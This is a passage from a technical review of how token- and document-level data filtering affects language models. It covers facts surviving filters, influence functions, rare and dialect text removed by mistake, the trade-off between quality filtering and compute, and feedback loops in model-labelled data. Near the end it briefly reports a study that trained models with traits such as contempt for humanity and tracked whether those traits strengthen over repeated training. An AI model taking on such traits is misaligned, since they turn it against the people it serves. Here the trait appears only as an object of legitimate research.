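Filtering may not work equally well for all knowledge. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch with and without sentences that contained a grammatical pattern or a fact. Filtering removed most of the models' knowledge of the grammatical patterns. For words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative like "not", the largest model preferred the correct sentence 86% of the time when trained on the full data and 54% when trained on the filtered data, where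 guessing would give 50%.

Facts were harder to remove by filtering. For a fact such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", the filter removed every sentence that named both Warsaw and Poland, and sentences that named only one if that name was not too common. In a model trained on Wikipedia, this reduced accuracy on facts with enough support in the text from 20.5% to 17.3%.

That small drop understates the effect, because new correct answers partly offset the losses. The full model got about 660 of the 3,221 facts right, and the filtered model got 261 of these (40%) wrong. The filtered model also got around 160 facts right that the full model had got wrong, partly because the removed names no longer competed as wrong answers. It still got about 60% of the original 660 right, even though the filter had removed every sentence it recognised as naming both halves of a fact.

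Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) compared a narrow filter with a broad one in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*. They continued training an English model on Persian text and tested it in Persian on 500 facts, with five possible answers for each.

| Removed from the Persian text | Share of text removed | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 46.6% |
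| Sentences naming both the subject and the answer | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| All sentences naming the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% |
| Random sentences naming neither | 7.8% | 47.2% |

The English model scored 26.0% before it had seen any Persian, and training on the full text added 20.6 points. The narrow filter removed about a third of that gain and the broad one more than two-thirds. Some of the remainder is knowledge carried over from English. Oji and colleagues suspect that the narrow filter failed because a model can connect a subject in one sentence with an answer in the next. If so, a developer who wants to keep a private fact about someone out of a model may need to flag every mention of that person, which would remove far more harmless text.

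### Tokens about a subject and tokens that teach it

A topical label is only a stand-in for how much worse the model would be at medicine if it had never trained on the token. Influence functions approximate that quantity directly. If $L_{\text{med}}$ is the loss on medical questions and $\hat\theta_{-i}$ stands for the parameters after training without the loss on token $i$, then

$$L_{\text{med}}(\hat\theta_{-i}) - L_{\text{med}}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N}\, q^\top H^{-1} g_i,$$

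where $N$ is the number of training tokens, $g_i$ is the gradient of the token's own loss, $q$ is the gradient of the medical loss, and $H$ describes how the average training loss curves around the final parameters. Nothing in the formula refers to the token's subject. A token counts if learning to predict it changes the parameters in a way that helps with medicine. The formula covers only the token's role as a target. Grosse and colleagues calculate its influence as context separately, which matters for choosing between loss masking and token removal.

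The two kinds of label can differ widely. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to rank the sentences in a Wikipedia corpus by how much they helped a small model learn each of 15 grammatical patterns. Among the 60,000 most influential sentences for a pattern, typically only 5.7% contained it. The rest often had a related structure. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" helped the model match reflexive pronouns to their subjects in much more complicated sentences.

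Dai and colleagues used retraining to test whether sentences that lack a pattern help a model learn it. Removing the 60,000 most influential of these sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, typically lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points more than removing similar sentences at random. For the five patterns with enough direct examples to compare, removing 60,000 direct examples lowered accuracy less than removing the influential sentences that lacked the pattern. The largest falls were mostly in patterns that the model had barely learned, so the effect may be smaller for well-established abilities.

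There is a similar gap for facts. Sindlinger and colleagues looked at facts that their Wikipedia model learned from the full text but not from the filtered text. On average, only 19% of the ten most influential sentences for each fact named both halves of it, and 66% named just one. Some of the sentences that named one half were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably ranked highly because the method gives extra weight to very short sentences.

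Influence scores have errors too, so developers can't simply use them in place of topical labels. EK-FAC was the least effective of the targeted methods in Rosser and Lee's test with known harmful data. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing one item at a time. If a model learns the same thing from a thousand sentences, removing one changes almost nothing, so each may get a low score even though the model depends on the group.

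Topical labels may be a better guide to which examples teach a model facts when the model is larger. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) reports that, as a model and its training data grow, the examples that influence its factual predictions increasingly coincide with those that state the facts. The finding doesn't extend to habits such as validating feelings, which have no subject matter for a labeller to recognise.

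## What is lost: rare and useful data removed by mistake

A labeller can be right about nearly all harmless text and still remove much of one useful topic. Suppose 50,000 of a million tokens are unwanted, and the labeller catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That makes 45,000 correct flags and 9,500 wrong ones, a precision of about 83%. Suppose also that 2,000 of the harmless tokens are about a useful topic close to the forget domain, and the labeller wrongly flags 40% of them. The topic loses 800 tokens, but this hardly changes the averages. Without those 800 errors, the labeller would have wrongly flagged 0.92% of harmless tokens instead of 1%, and its precision would have been 84%.

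A filter could easily remove rare and useful data by mistake near the boundary of Rathi and Radford's definition of medicine, which includes medical genetics but not other genetics, although the two share much of their vocabulary. They checked for damage by measuring the model's average loss on biology papers, which would not reveal heavy damage to one branch of the subject. Glarou and Jaggi's measurement of the harm to biology is also an average.

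To find such losses, a developer has to choose topics in advance and audit the labeller on a separate sample from each. In the example, a random sample of 1,000 harmless tokens from all topics would include only about two from the small topic.

Counting words is a quicker check. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes filtering violent and sexual images out of an image generator's training data. OpenAI counted selected words, such as "parent" and "kid", in the captions before and after filtering, which took a few minutes for hundreds of millions of images. With a token filter, a developer could compare how often the labeller flags words such as "chromosome" and "enzyme". This only finds losses in topics the developer thought to check.

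### Lowering the threshold

Rathi and Radford tested the effect of lowering the threshold to catch more unwanted tokens. They trained several series of models of up to 521 million parameters, masking the loss on a different share of tokens in each series. Flagging more tokens made the models worse at medicine, the unwanted subject, but also raised their loss on everything else. Larger models recovered more of what they were meant to retain, and the heavily filtered ones came closer to the ideal of a high loss on medicine and a low loss elsewhere.

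Their explanation is that a low threshold removes nearly all the unwanted text but only part of the harmless text. Suppose, in the example above, a lower threshold raises the catch rate from 90% to 99% and the share of harmless tokens wrongly flagged from 1% to 20%. The unwanted text left in the data falls tenfold, from 5,000 tokens to 500, while the harmless text falls by about a fifth, from 940,500 tokens to 760,000. A large model can learn a subject from fewer examples, so the remaining harmless text can be enough.

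Rathi and Radford conclude that even a poor labeller can make a good filter if the developer has enough compute. This conclusion extrapolates well beyond the models they trained for this test. The approach also works only for subjects that keep a reasonable amount of text. If the lower threshold raises the small topic's losses from 40% to 95%, only 100 of its 2,000 tokens remain, and those will be the ones least like the forget domain. More compute can't recover facts that appeared only in the 1,900 removed tokens.

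OpenAI set a low threshold for its image filter, reasoning that it is much easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filter discarded about 5% of the data, and most of the discarded images didn't break OpenAI's content policy. The reasoning makes sense for dangerous material, but it depends on someone noticing what is missing and putting it back.

Filtering whole documents makes it harder to choose a threshold. By Rathi and Radford's labels, only 23% of the documents in their corpus contain no medical tokens, and 37% are more than a tenth medical. In the remaining 40% or so, medical tokens make up a tenth of the text or less, and a document filter can't remove them without also removing the rest.

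Where a small leak does little harm, a developer can soften these losses by downweighting tokens near the threshold instead of masking them.

No threshold is right for some text. A paper on how a virus enters human cells could help both a vaccine researcher and someone trying to build a weapon, and even a perfect labeller would have to either keep it or remove it. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users a copy retrained on the missing text. This would help an approved laboratory, but not a student or a small clinic without access. It also wouldn't restore useful text that the developer hasn't noticed is missing, because neither model would be trained on it.

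### Rare examples that a model has to memorise

Losing a few hundred tokens matters most when a topic has few to begin with. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argues mathematically that a model sometimes has to memorise rare examples, including useless ones, to be as accurate as possible. The argument is about classification, in which a model learns to label each example, such as with the kind of animal in a photograph.

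For a training set $S$, Feldman measures how far a model has memorised the label $y_i$ of example $x_i$ as

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[h_S(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr[h_{S \setminus i}(x_i) = y_i],$$

where $h_S$ is a model trained on the whole set and $h_{S \setminus i}$ is one trained without that example. A high value means that the model gets the example right only because it has seen it, since the rest of the data doesn't reveal the answer.

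Photographs of birds show many combinations of species, angle and setting. The distribution is "long-tailed", meaning that a few combinations are common and a great many are rare. In a set of $n$ photographs, some combinations will appear exactly once. Memorising the label of one of these helps if its true frequency is around $1/n$, because the combination will probably appear again, but is useless if it is far rarer. A single example doesn't show how rare its combination is, so a model that avoids memorising the useless examples will also miss some useful ones.

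Feldman turns this into a lower bound on the model's error:

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest possible error} + \tau \cdot \mathbb{E}[m], \qquad \tau = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2 (1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha (1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of one-off training examples that the model labels wrongly, $\alpha$ is the frequency of a combination, and $\tau$ is the expected frequency of a combination that appeared exactly once. Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 combinations and 50,000 training examples, and the $i$-th most common combination has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. Then $\tau$ is about $0.47/n$, and 17% of the examples are one-offs. A model that guesses their labels from ten equally common classes will get nine in ten wrong. This adds about 7 percentage points to an error rate that could have been 15%.

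Differential privacy provides some indirect evidence. This way of training strictly limits how much any one example can affect the model, which prevents it from memorising single labels. Feldman cites work in which private training reduced accuracy from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers, but only from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits, an easier task. Private training has other drawbacks, so memorisation may not explain the whole difference.

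*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) points out that the argument assumes that rare groups make up a significant part of the data, such as 5% to 10%, that the learner can't tell unusual but genuine examples from noise, and that few of the labels are wrong. Feldman also assumes that learning one example of a group improves the model's predictions on the rest of that group.

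Feldman's theory doesn't cover models that write text, but predicting the next token is similar enough to the tasks it does cover to suggest where filtering could go wrong. A corpus might contain, for example, one sentence naming the only treatment for a rare disease and one random username. If a model memorises both, Zhang and colleagues' likelihood signal will be high for both, and a filter based on it would remove the treatment along with the username. A labeller that recognises usernames and phone numbers by their form could distinguish the two, because it uses outside knowledge that the learner in Feldman's theory doesn't have. For private details, filtering with labels based on content should therefore remove less rare knowledge than filtering with labels based on memorisation.

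The goldfish loss has a similar drawback. If a fact appears once and depends on a single token, there is a 25% to 33% chance that training skips that token and the model never learns to produce it. Benchmarks may not reveal this, because they probably mostly test facts that appear many times in a corpus.

### Filters that fall unevenly on people

Dialects and small communities are also in the long tail, and the best-known evidence of harm from filtering concerns them. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) studied C4, a large collection of web pages that Google used to train its T5 models. C4's developers had deleted every page that contained a word from a list of sexual and offensive terms. Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version that skipped this step and found that the word list had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32%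 of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. They estimated each document's dialect with a model built from geolocated tweets and US census data, so the labels describe the language of a document rather than its author.

The developers deleted much text that they hadn't meant to remove. In a sample of 100,000 deleted documents, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. In a small sample of deleted documents containing the word "gay", 36% were neither offensive nor sexual.

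The word list removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, presumably because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word. A filter that removed only the listed words, or the sentences containing them, would have kept most of that text. African American English would still have been rare in C4. It makes up 0.07% of the remaining documents, and since the word list removed 42% of the documents in the dialect, it must have made up only about 0.11% before the list was applied.

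In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four ways to make GPT-2 less toxic. One method, which steers the model away from toxic text as it generates, doubled its perplexity on harmless tweets in White-aligned English but quadrupled it on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Stronger steering widened gaps like this. With another method, perplexity on African American English rose from about three times that on White-aligned English to almost 400 times at the strongest setting.

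Only one of the four methods, further training on non-toxic comments, resembles data filtering. But Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the toxicity labels, and a data filter trained on the same labels would have the same problem. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for toxic language. Many toxic comments also target minorities, so a classifier learns to associate any mention of minorities with toxicity.

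OpenAI found a similar effect in images. Its filter reduced the frequency of "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. For the prompt "a ceo", a model trained on the filtered data produced almost only images of men, while one trained on unfiltered data also produced some of women. OpenAI suspected this was because the original images showed women in sexualised contexts more often, and that its classifiers might also be biased.

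It corrected the imbalance by reweighting the images that were left. Its own illustration starts with equal numbers of cats and dogs. If a filter removes 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats, the remaining images are two-thirds cats, and doubling the loss on every dog restores the balance. To avoid choosing the categories by hand, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether an image $x$ came from the filtered or the unfiltered data, and gave each image the weight

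$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}.$$

An image that the classifier rates 80% likely to be from the unfiltered data gets a weight of 4. With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within 1% of their original values.

A developer could reweight text in the same way, by giving some of the remaining tokens a weight above 1. This can't bring back a dialect that the filter removed completely, and a large weight on a few examples makes a model more likely to memorise them. Reweighting could also partly undo a filter for a forget domain. Unfiltered text contains more medicine than filtered text, so the classifier would give a high weight to any medical passage that the filter had missed. OpenAI deliberately used a weak classifier so that it would respond to broad categories and not learn the filter's rule. For a medical filter, it may be safer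 to base the weights on something unrelated to medicine, such as dialect.

OpenAI later loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card*. These changes gave it more training data and reduced the bias against women.

More recent work suggests that text filters still have uneven effects, which depend heavily on the type of filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to web pages from August 2024 and counted the mentions of named people that each one removed. They grouped the people by gender and by whether they were Western or "post-colonial", a category that includes ethnic minorities in Western countries. The table gives the results for five of the filters.

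| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier used for Dolma, an open corpus | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Perspective, a toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Quality classifier based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier based on pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

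The word list removed mentions of women almost twice as often as mentions of men, while Perspective treated the groups nearly alike. Some of the difference is to be expected from a filter for sexual content, since pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women that it and similar filters removed. The quality classifiers removed far more text and affected men more. They were also poor at removing harmful text. The stricter one discarded 45% of all sentences but only about 31% of those that the other filters flagged as harmful. The study covers only people well known enough to have an entry in Wikidata, a public database, so it can't show what happens to text by or about everyone else.

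Quality filters may also be the main problem for slang. *SLAyiNG* (2025) examined how well a model trained on Dolma predicted examples of queer slang. The model did worse on examples that Dolma's quality filter rated poorly, while the toxicity scores made no significant difference. This is only a correlation, and text with a low quality score may be harder to predict for other reasons. *Data Caricatures* (2025) finds that modern open corpora still often underrepresent and misrepresent African American English.

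Removing toxic text can also reduce bias. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) removed the 3.4% of sentences that were toxic or hateful from a small training corpus, and the resulting models were significantly less biased and slightly less capable. Removing the same number of harmless sentences reduced capability about as much but did not reduce bias as much, so the drop in bias came from removing the toxicity. When a language model rewrote the toxic sentences instead, capability rose slightly, but bias fell surprisingly little.

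These measures of bias concern how a model portrays people, whereas Xu and colleagues measured how well it handles their language. A filter can improve the portrayal but worsen the handling of language, so developers need to test both. Later models can handle that language even less well if a model trained on the filtered text helps to label the next corpus.

### Whether filtering still pays as compute grows

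Most of the text that developers filter out of web data is removed because it seems low in quality, not because it seems dangerous. They expect a model to learn more from better text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether quality filtering still helps when compute is plentiful. If it doesn't, wrongly discarded text is more useful than small experiments suggest.

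One study filtered a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, into five versions that kept between 2% and 50% of it. It trained models of up to a billion parameters on the full sample and on each version, repeating the data as often as it helped. A model with 15 million parameters did better when trained on most of the filtered versions than on the full sample, however long it trained. From 330 million parameters upwards, models trained on the full sample eventually beat those trained on any of the five. The test text came from three cleaner collections, so the models trained on the full sample weren't just better at predicting junk.

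Mohri and colleagues also added documents with their words in random order to the training data. This made small models worse, but a 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with most amounts of this text than without it. A shuffled sentence about France still shows that "Paris" and "France" tend to appear together. False statements are different, because a model trained repeatedly on the claim that Copenhagen is the capital of France will presumably learn it. In a brief search, though, web pages that supported the correct answer to an exam question outnumbered those that contradicted it by at least ten to one.

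Unfiltered text does better than filtered text only after a great deal of compute. A billion-parameter model needed about one pass over the unfiltered 670-million-token sample before it did better than with text filtered by RefinedWeb, a set of fairly loose filters. With a sample of 10 billion tokens, it needed about ten passes. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that for their full archive of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text would do better at around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times the figure they cite for the largest training runs. This estimate is very uncertain because the full archive is 24,000 times the size of the largest sample they tested.

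Until then, they expect filtering to remain important when compute is limited. *TBDFiltering* (2026) supports this for a more ordinary compute budget. In its experiments, Gemma 3 models of various sizes trained on 172 billion tokens of web text did significantly better on eight tasks when a filter had chosen the text than when the text was a random sample.

*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, compared ten passes over a strictly filtered dataset with one pass over a dataset ten times as large. For the same total amount of training, the smaller dataset gave better results. However, the larger dataset had already been filtered. It was a version of RefinedWeb, which keeps only 13% of raw web text by Mohri and colleagues' count, and the smaller dataset was the best tenth of it. Ten passes over the same text also did worse than one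 pass over fresh text of the same quality. A model with 12.6 billion parameters averaged 0.550 across 22 tasks with fresh text and 0.489 with ten passes. Doubling the weight decay raised the ten-pass score to 0.523, and without such an adjustment the strictly filtered data lost its advantage.

The two studies are compatible, because Fang and colleagues fixed the amount of training while Mohri and colleagues let each model train for as long as it kept improving. Fang and colleagues expect the strict filter to do worse when data is much scarcer than compute. They also measured only performance, and ten passes over the same text would make a model more likely to reproduce it word for word. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) reports that repeating even part of the data can make training less efficient, at least in models of up to 344 million parameters.

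Mohri and colleagues' results suggest that the harmless text a forget-domain filter removes by mistake becomes more valuable as compute grows. This is compatible with Rathi and Radford's finding that heavy filtering harms larger models less, because a large model may lose less than a small one and still do better with the text left in. The overall loss should be modest in either case, because a token filter that flags 5% or 20% of a corpus leaves far more text than a quality filter that discards 87% or 98%. But both quality-filter studies report averages over broad tests, so neither shows the effect on a small topic or a dialect.

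Fang and colleagues also tested varying how many copies of each document the model sees, a gentler alternative to deletion. They ranked documents by a quality score and by how often they were duplicated on the web, and included up to four copies of the best. When the available data was about twice what the model needed, this did better than keeping one copy of each top document and dropping the rest. It is like downweighting whole documents, since mediocre text stays in but counts for less. The ranking can still undervalue some text. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* warns developers not to remove useful text in rare languages or minority subjects just because it looks repetitive.

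## Feedback loops when a model labels its own training data

A labeller that never changes makes the same mistakes on every batch of text. If it wrongly flags 40% of the tokens on a small topic, every model trained on its labels loses about 40% of the training tokens on that topic. The loss can grow if each model helps to label text for the next one, because a model trained on little text about a topic may label that text badly, and its successor may then be trained on even less of it.

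A feedback loop forms when a model labels a batch of text, a developer trains on the tokens that pass the filter, and the resulting model labels the next batch. One cycle can take a year if each generation of models labels the data for the next. It can also take a single training step, as in *ssToken*, where the current model's losses help determine which tokens to train on.

### Labelling text and writing it

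The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between models that select from existing text and models that write their own training data. Both kinds can narrow the range of text their successors see, but only a model that writes can add false statements of its own. Much of the research on feedback loops concerns models that write, so it is only indirect evidence about labelling.

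Models already influence which text other models are trained on. FineWeb-Edu, the web collection used in most of the medical filtering experiments, consists of pages selected with a classifier trained on Llama-3-70B's ratings. This would become a feedback loop if a later Llama model were trained on FineWeb-Edu and then rated pages for the next collection. Yang and colleagues describe Craw4LLM, which uses a model's scores to decide which pages to download. It reaches over 95% of the performance of an ideal selection while downloading 21% of the pages. This saves effort, but developers can't later relabel pages they never downloaded.

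### One labeller for every round, or a new one each time

The clearest test of a labelling loop is in *Token Cleaning*, which compares a fixed labeller with one that changes as training proceeds. Both versions give each token the score

$$\text{score}(x_i) = \ell_{\text{base}}(x_i) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(x_i),$$

where "base" is the model before fine-tuning and "ref" is a reference model. This is excess loss with an unchanging base model in place of the model being trained. The method ranks tokens across the whole dataset, keeps the top 60% and masks the loss on the rest.

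The researchers divided 50,000 prompts and responses into five equal parts. They fine-tuned the base model on every response token in the first part, which gave them the first reference model. In the fixed version, this model scores the whole dataset once, and the base model then trains on the surviving tokens. In the updated version, which the paper calls "self-evolving", the reference model scores only the second part and trains further on what survives. It then scores the third part, and so on. After four rounds, the latest reference model is the finished model. (The text keeps the base model fixed throughout, although the algorithm listing compares each reference model with the one before it.)

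### When cleaning should help

The paper also derives a condition for when cleaning is worth the lost data. It assumes that every token is truly either useful or useless, and defines the label noise $\eta$ as the share of tokens with the wrong label. Without cleaning, training treats every response token as useful, so the noise is simply the share of useless ones. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a model trained on all $M$ tokens then satisfies

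$$\text{error} \le \eta + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{M}}.$$

More data shrinks the second term but not the first. Cleaning can reduce the first term, but if it keeps only a share $r$ of the tokens, it replaces $M$ with $rM$ and increases the second. The bound is lower with cleaning when

$$\eta_{\text{before}} - \eta_{\text{after}} \ge \sqrt{2\ln(4/\delta)}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{1}{M}}\cdot\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{r}}-1\right).$$

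This comparison uses two bounds, each of which can fail, so it holds with probability at least $1-2\delta$, or 90% when $\delta = 0.05$. If the method keeps 60% of tokens, the noise has to fall by about 0.09 percentage points for a million tokens and by 2.7 points for a thousand. Small groups of tokens therefore gain least from the same improvement in labels.

Even 2.7 points is a modest requirement if a large share of the tokens are useless. A greater danger for a small subject is that cleaning makes its labels worse. Keeping a fixed share of tokens can do this even if the method ranks them perfectly. If 90% of the tokens in a dataset are useful and the method keeps 60%, it discards a third of the useful tokens, and the share of wrong labels rises from 10% to 30%. Ranking tokens across the whole dataset helps somewhat, because the method can then keep a larger share of tokens from some subjects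 than from others.

The condition compares upper limits on error, so meeting it doesn't guarantee that the cleaned model is better. It also assumes that tokens are independent and that each context has only one correct next token, and neither is true of ordinary text.

The analysis predicts that results on different subjects will diverge over several rounds. On a subject with many useful tokens and accurate labels, each round produces a better reference model, which labels the next part more accurately. On a subject with few useful tokens, the first reference model may be worse than the base model. Its scores then favour the wrong tokens, and training on those tokens makes the model even worse. On subjects between these extremes, the model improves unsteadily. The paper calls this the Matthew effect, after the saying that the rich get richer and the poor get poorer.

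### What happened over four rounds

The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks.

| Model | No cleaning | Fixed reference | Updated reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 49.87 | 51.98 | 53.00 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 56.70 | 58.90 | 59.20 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.64 | 55.20 | 55.00 |

Updating the reference worked better than keeping it fixed for both LLaMA models, though only slightly at eight billion parameters, and slightly worse for Mistral. The paper gives an average of 54.12 for Mistral without cleaning, but the seven scores it lists average 54.64.

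The averages don't show how results differed between subjects. For LLaMA-3.2-3B, the updated version's average score rose from 51.3 after the first round to 53.0 after the fourth, but its MMLU score fell every round.

| Benchmark | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 45.46 | 46.67 | 48.91 | 51.07 |
| TyDiQA (questions in several languages) | 50.05 | 53.18 | 54.36 | 56.38 |
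| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 45.91 | 46.51 | 46.43 | 45.99 |
| MMLU (broad factual knowledge) | 57.31 | 56.89 | 56.43 | 56.18 |

The final MMLU score was slightly below the base model's 56.29 and almost a point below the fixed version's 57.09. Discarding more tokens seems to worsen the decline. Between the first and last rounds, MMLU fell by 1.81 points when the method kept 30% of tokens and by 0.27 when it kept 90%.

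These changes are small, and the experiment doesn't isolate their cause. The updated version uses different labels from the fixed one, but it also trains in stages, each continuing from the last. The paper doesn't include a model trained in the same stages on labels from the fixed reference, which would have separated the two effects.

The benchmarks on which scores fell also varied between models, so a developer would have trouble predicting which subjects a loop will harm. MMLU fell by 0.58 points on LLaMA-3.1-8B and stayed level on Mistral. LogiQA, a reasoning test, rose slightly on the smaller LLaMA but fell from 28.68 to 26.05 on the larger one. Mistral's biggest loss was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where its score fell from 84.03 to 81.28.

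The scores also spread further apart with each round in all three models, which the paper interprets as a clearer separation between useful and useless tokens. But the loop could produce the same pattern even if the labels were wrong. Each round trains the reference model on tokens that it scored highly, which lowers its loss on similar tokens and raises their scores in the next round. Selecting data by a signal can therefore make that signal less informative.

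*ssToken*, a later paper by other researchers, reran cleaning with and without the loop and reported the better version for each model. On two LLaMA models, cleaning beat training on every token by 1.5 and 1.7 points. On Qwen-2.5-14B it gained only 0.4 points, and on Qwen-2.5-7B it lost 0.9. The benefits of cleaning therefore don't carry over to every model family, with or without the loop.

### What a filtered model can still recognise

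*Token Cleaning* uses a loop to select useful tokens, but no comparable experiment has used one to keep out a forget domain. Rathi and Radford used a labeller that never changed, but their probes on the resulting models give some idea of what a loop might do. The filtered models could still distinguish medical text from other text, while small token-filtered models had difficulty distinguishing neurology from infectious disease.

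A model trained without medical documents was much better at telling the two branches apart, but all the models separated either branch from non-medical text about equally well. This fits Rathi and Radford's explanation of their refusal results, that a token-filtered model mainly separates familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, since both branches of medicine would be unfamiliar to it.

If so, a filtered model could probably help keep the same subject out of its successor's training data. It would be much less useful to a developer who wanted to change what is filtered, for instance by letting neurology back in while still excluding infectious disease. The filtered model also supplied only the activations for the probes. Their training labels came from the original autoencoder, which a closed loop would not have.

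A probe that relies on unfamiliarity might also wrongly flag other unfamiliar text as medical, such as text in a rare dialect or about a new field of science. The next model would then train on less of this text, making it even more unfamiliar. Nobody has trained successive generations of models this way, so this feedback loop is inferred from one generation. Adding labelled examples of such text to the probe's training set might prevent the problem.

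The text that each generation filters also matters. Suppose a corpus contains 2,000 harmless tokens on a small topic, and the first labeller wrongly removes 40% of them, leaving 1,200. Running the same labeller again on the filtered corpus should remove few more, because it has already kept these tokens once. A new labeller with the same error rate but independent errors would leave 720, and a third would leave 432. If each generation filters the original text instead, 1,200 tokens survive every time unless the error rate rises, so keeping the original text is a simple precaution against compounding losses.

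### How far a bias can grow

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) derives a limit on how far such a loop can amplify a bias. Its example is a service that tags photographs. Some users post the tags online, where the developer later collects them as training data. In each round, the dataset gains $m$ new examples labelled by people and $k$ labelled by the current model, and the developer trains a new model on everything collected so far.

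Suppose that a model trained on any version of this dataset exaggerates its bias by at most $\epsilon$. If the error $\epsilon$ doesn't increase as the dataset grows, the bias of every later model stays within

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\epsilon$$

of the bias in the human labels, however many rounds there are.

The limit makes sense if one considers the point at which the data stops changing. Let $b$ be the extra bias in the dataset at that point. The model's labels have an extra bias of $b+\epsilon$, the human labels have none, and the new examples must have the same average as the old ones:

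$$b = \frac{k}{m+k}(b+\epsilon), \qquad \text{so} \qquad b+\epsilon = \frac{m+k}{m}\,\epsilon.$$

The limit is $2\epsilon$ if half of the new labels come from the model and $5\epsilon$ if 80% do. With no new human labels, the formula gives no limit.

The size of $\epsilon$ depends on how the model chooses labels. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photographs of healthcare workers who could be either doctors or nurses, in a dataset where two-thirds of them are nurses. A model that always picks the most likely label would call all of them nurses, while one that samples from its predicted probabilities would call two-thirds of them nurses and leave the proportion unchanged.

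In one experiment, half of the images in a dataset showed dogs. When the model supplied 80% of new labels during feedback, the share of images it labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points. Overall accuracy meanwhile improved because the dataset was growing, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have missed the bias.

Gender labels were much less stable. For a group of activities where 70% of the human labels were "female", the first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, this rose to 97% when the model supplied 80% of new labels and 95% when it supplied half. Most of the distortion was already present in the first model, before any of its labels were added to the data.

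A token labeller with a threshold resembles the model that always gives the most likely answer. Suppose "chromosome" is medical in 60% of a certain kind of sentence, and a probe can't distinguish the medical uses from the others, so it gives every case a probability of 0.6. If the threshold is 0.5, the labeller flags them all, and a new probe trained on those labels would learn that the word is always medical in such sentences. Storing the probability instead of a yes-or-no label would preserve the uncertainty, and the developer could use the probability to downweight the token. This is untested for token filters. The theory also assumes that only the labels change between rounds, whereas a filter changes which text the next model learns from.

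### Loops in which models write the text

Training a model on its own answers can lead to difficult material being neglected. Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, using models that answer mathematics questions about images. In each of five rounds, the current model wrote several answers to each of about 8,000 problems, and the researchers trained the original model again on the correct answers.

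The original problems were spread fairly evenly over five difficulty levels, but the easiest level supplied 51.1% of the surviving answers and the hardest almost none. Problems that the model always solved made up a growing share of the data over the rounds. Correct answers to the hardest problems became 56.5% shorter, and by the fifth round they were the shortest of any level. Writing more answers per problem helped only at first. After the first round, a model that wrote 16 answers per problem scored 3.89 points higher than one that wrote four, but after the fifth it scored 0.39 points lower.

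The filter in this experiment made no obvious labelling errors, since it simply checked final answers. The imbalance arose because the model produced more usable data where it was already strong. A labelling loop could produce the same imbalance if its labels are best on the subjects the model knows best.

Personality traits and beliefs are less likely to keep strengthening over repeated rounds of training. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, then repeatedly trained models on text written by their predecessors. The trait became much stronger in only 12 of 270 trials with free-form documents, and it usually stayed level or faded. The rare increases were also sensitive to small changes in the setup. In one setting, a trait that grew when the researchers started with 24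 examples almost vanished with 26. Strong increases in the document trials usually also made the text less coherent.

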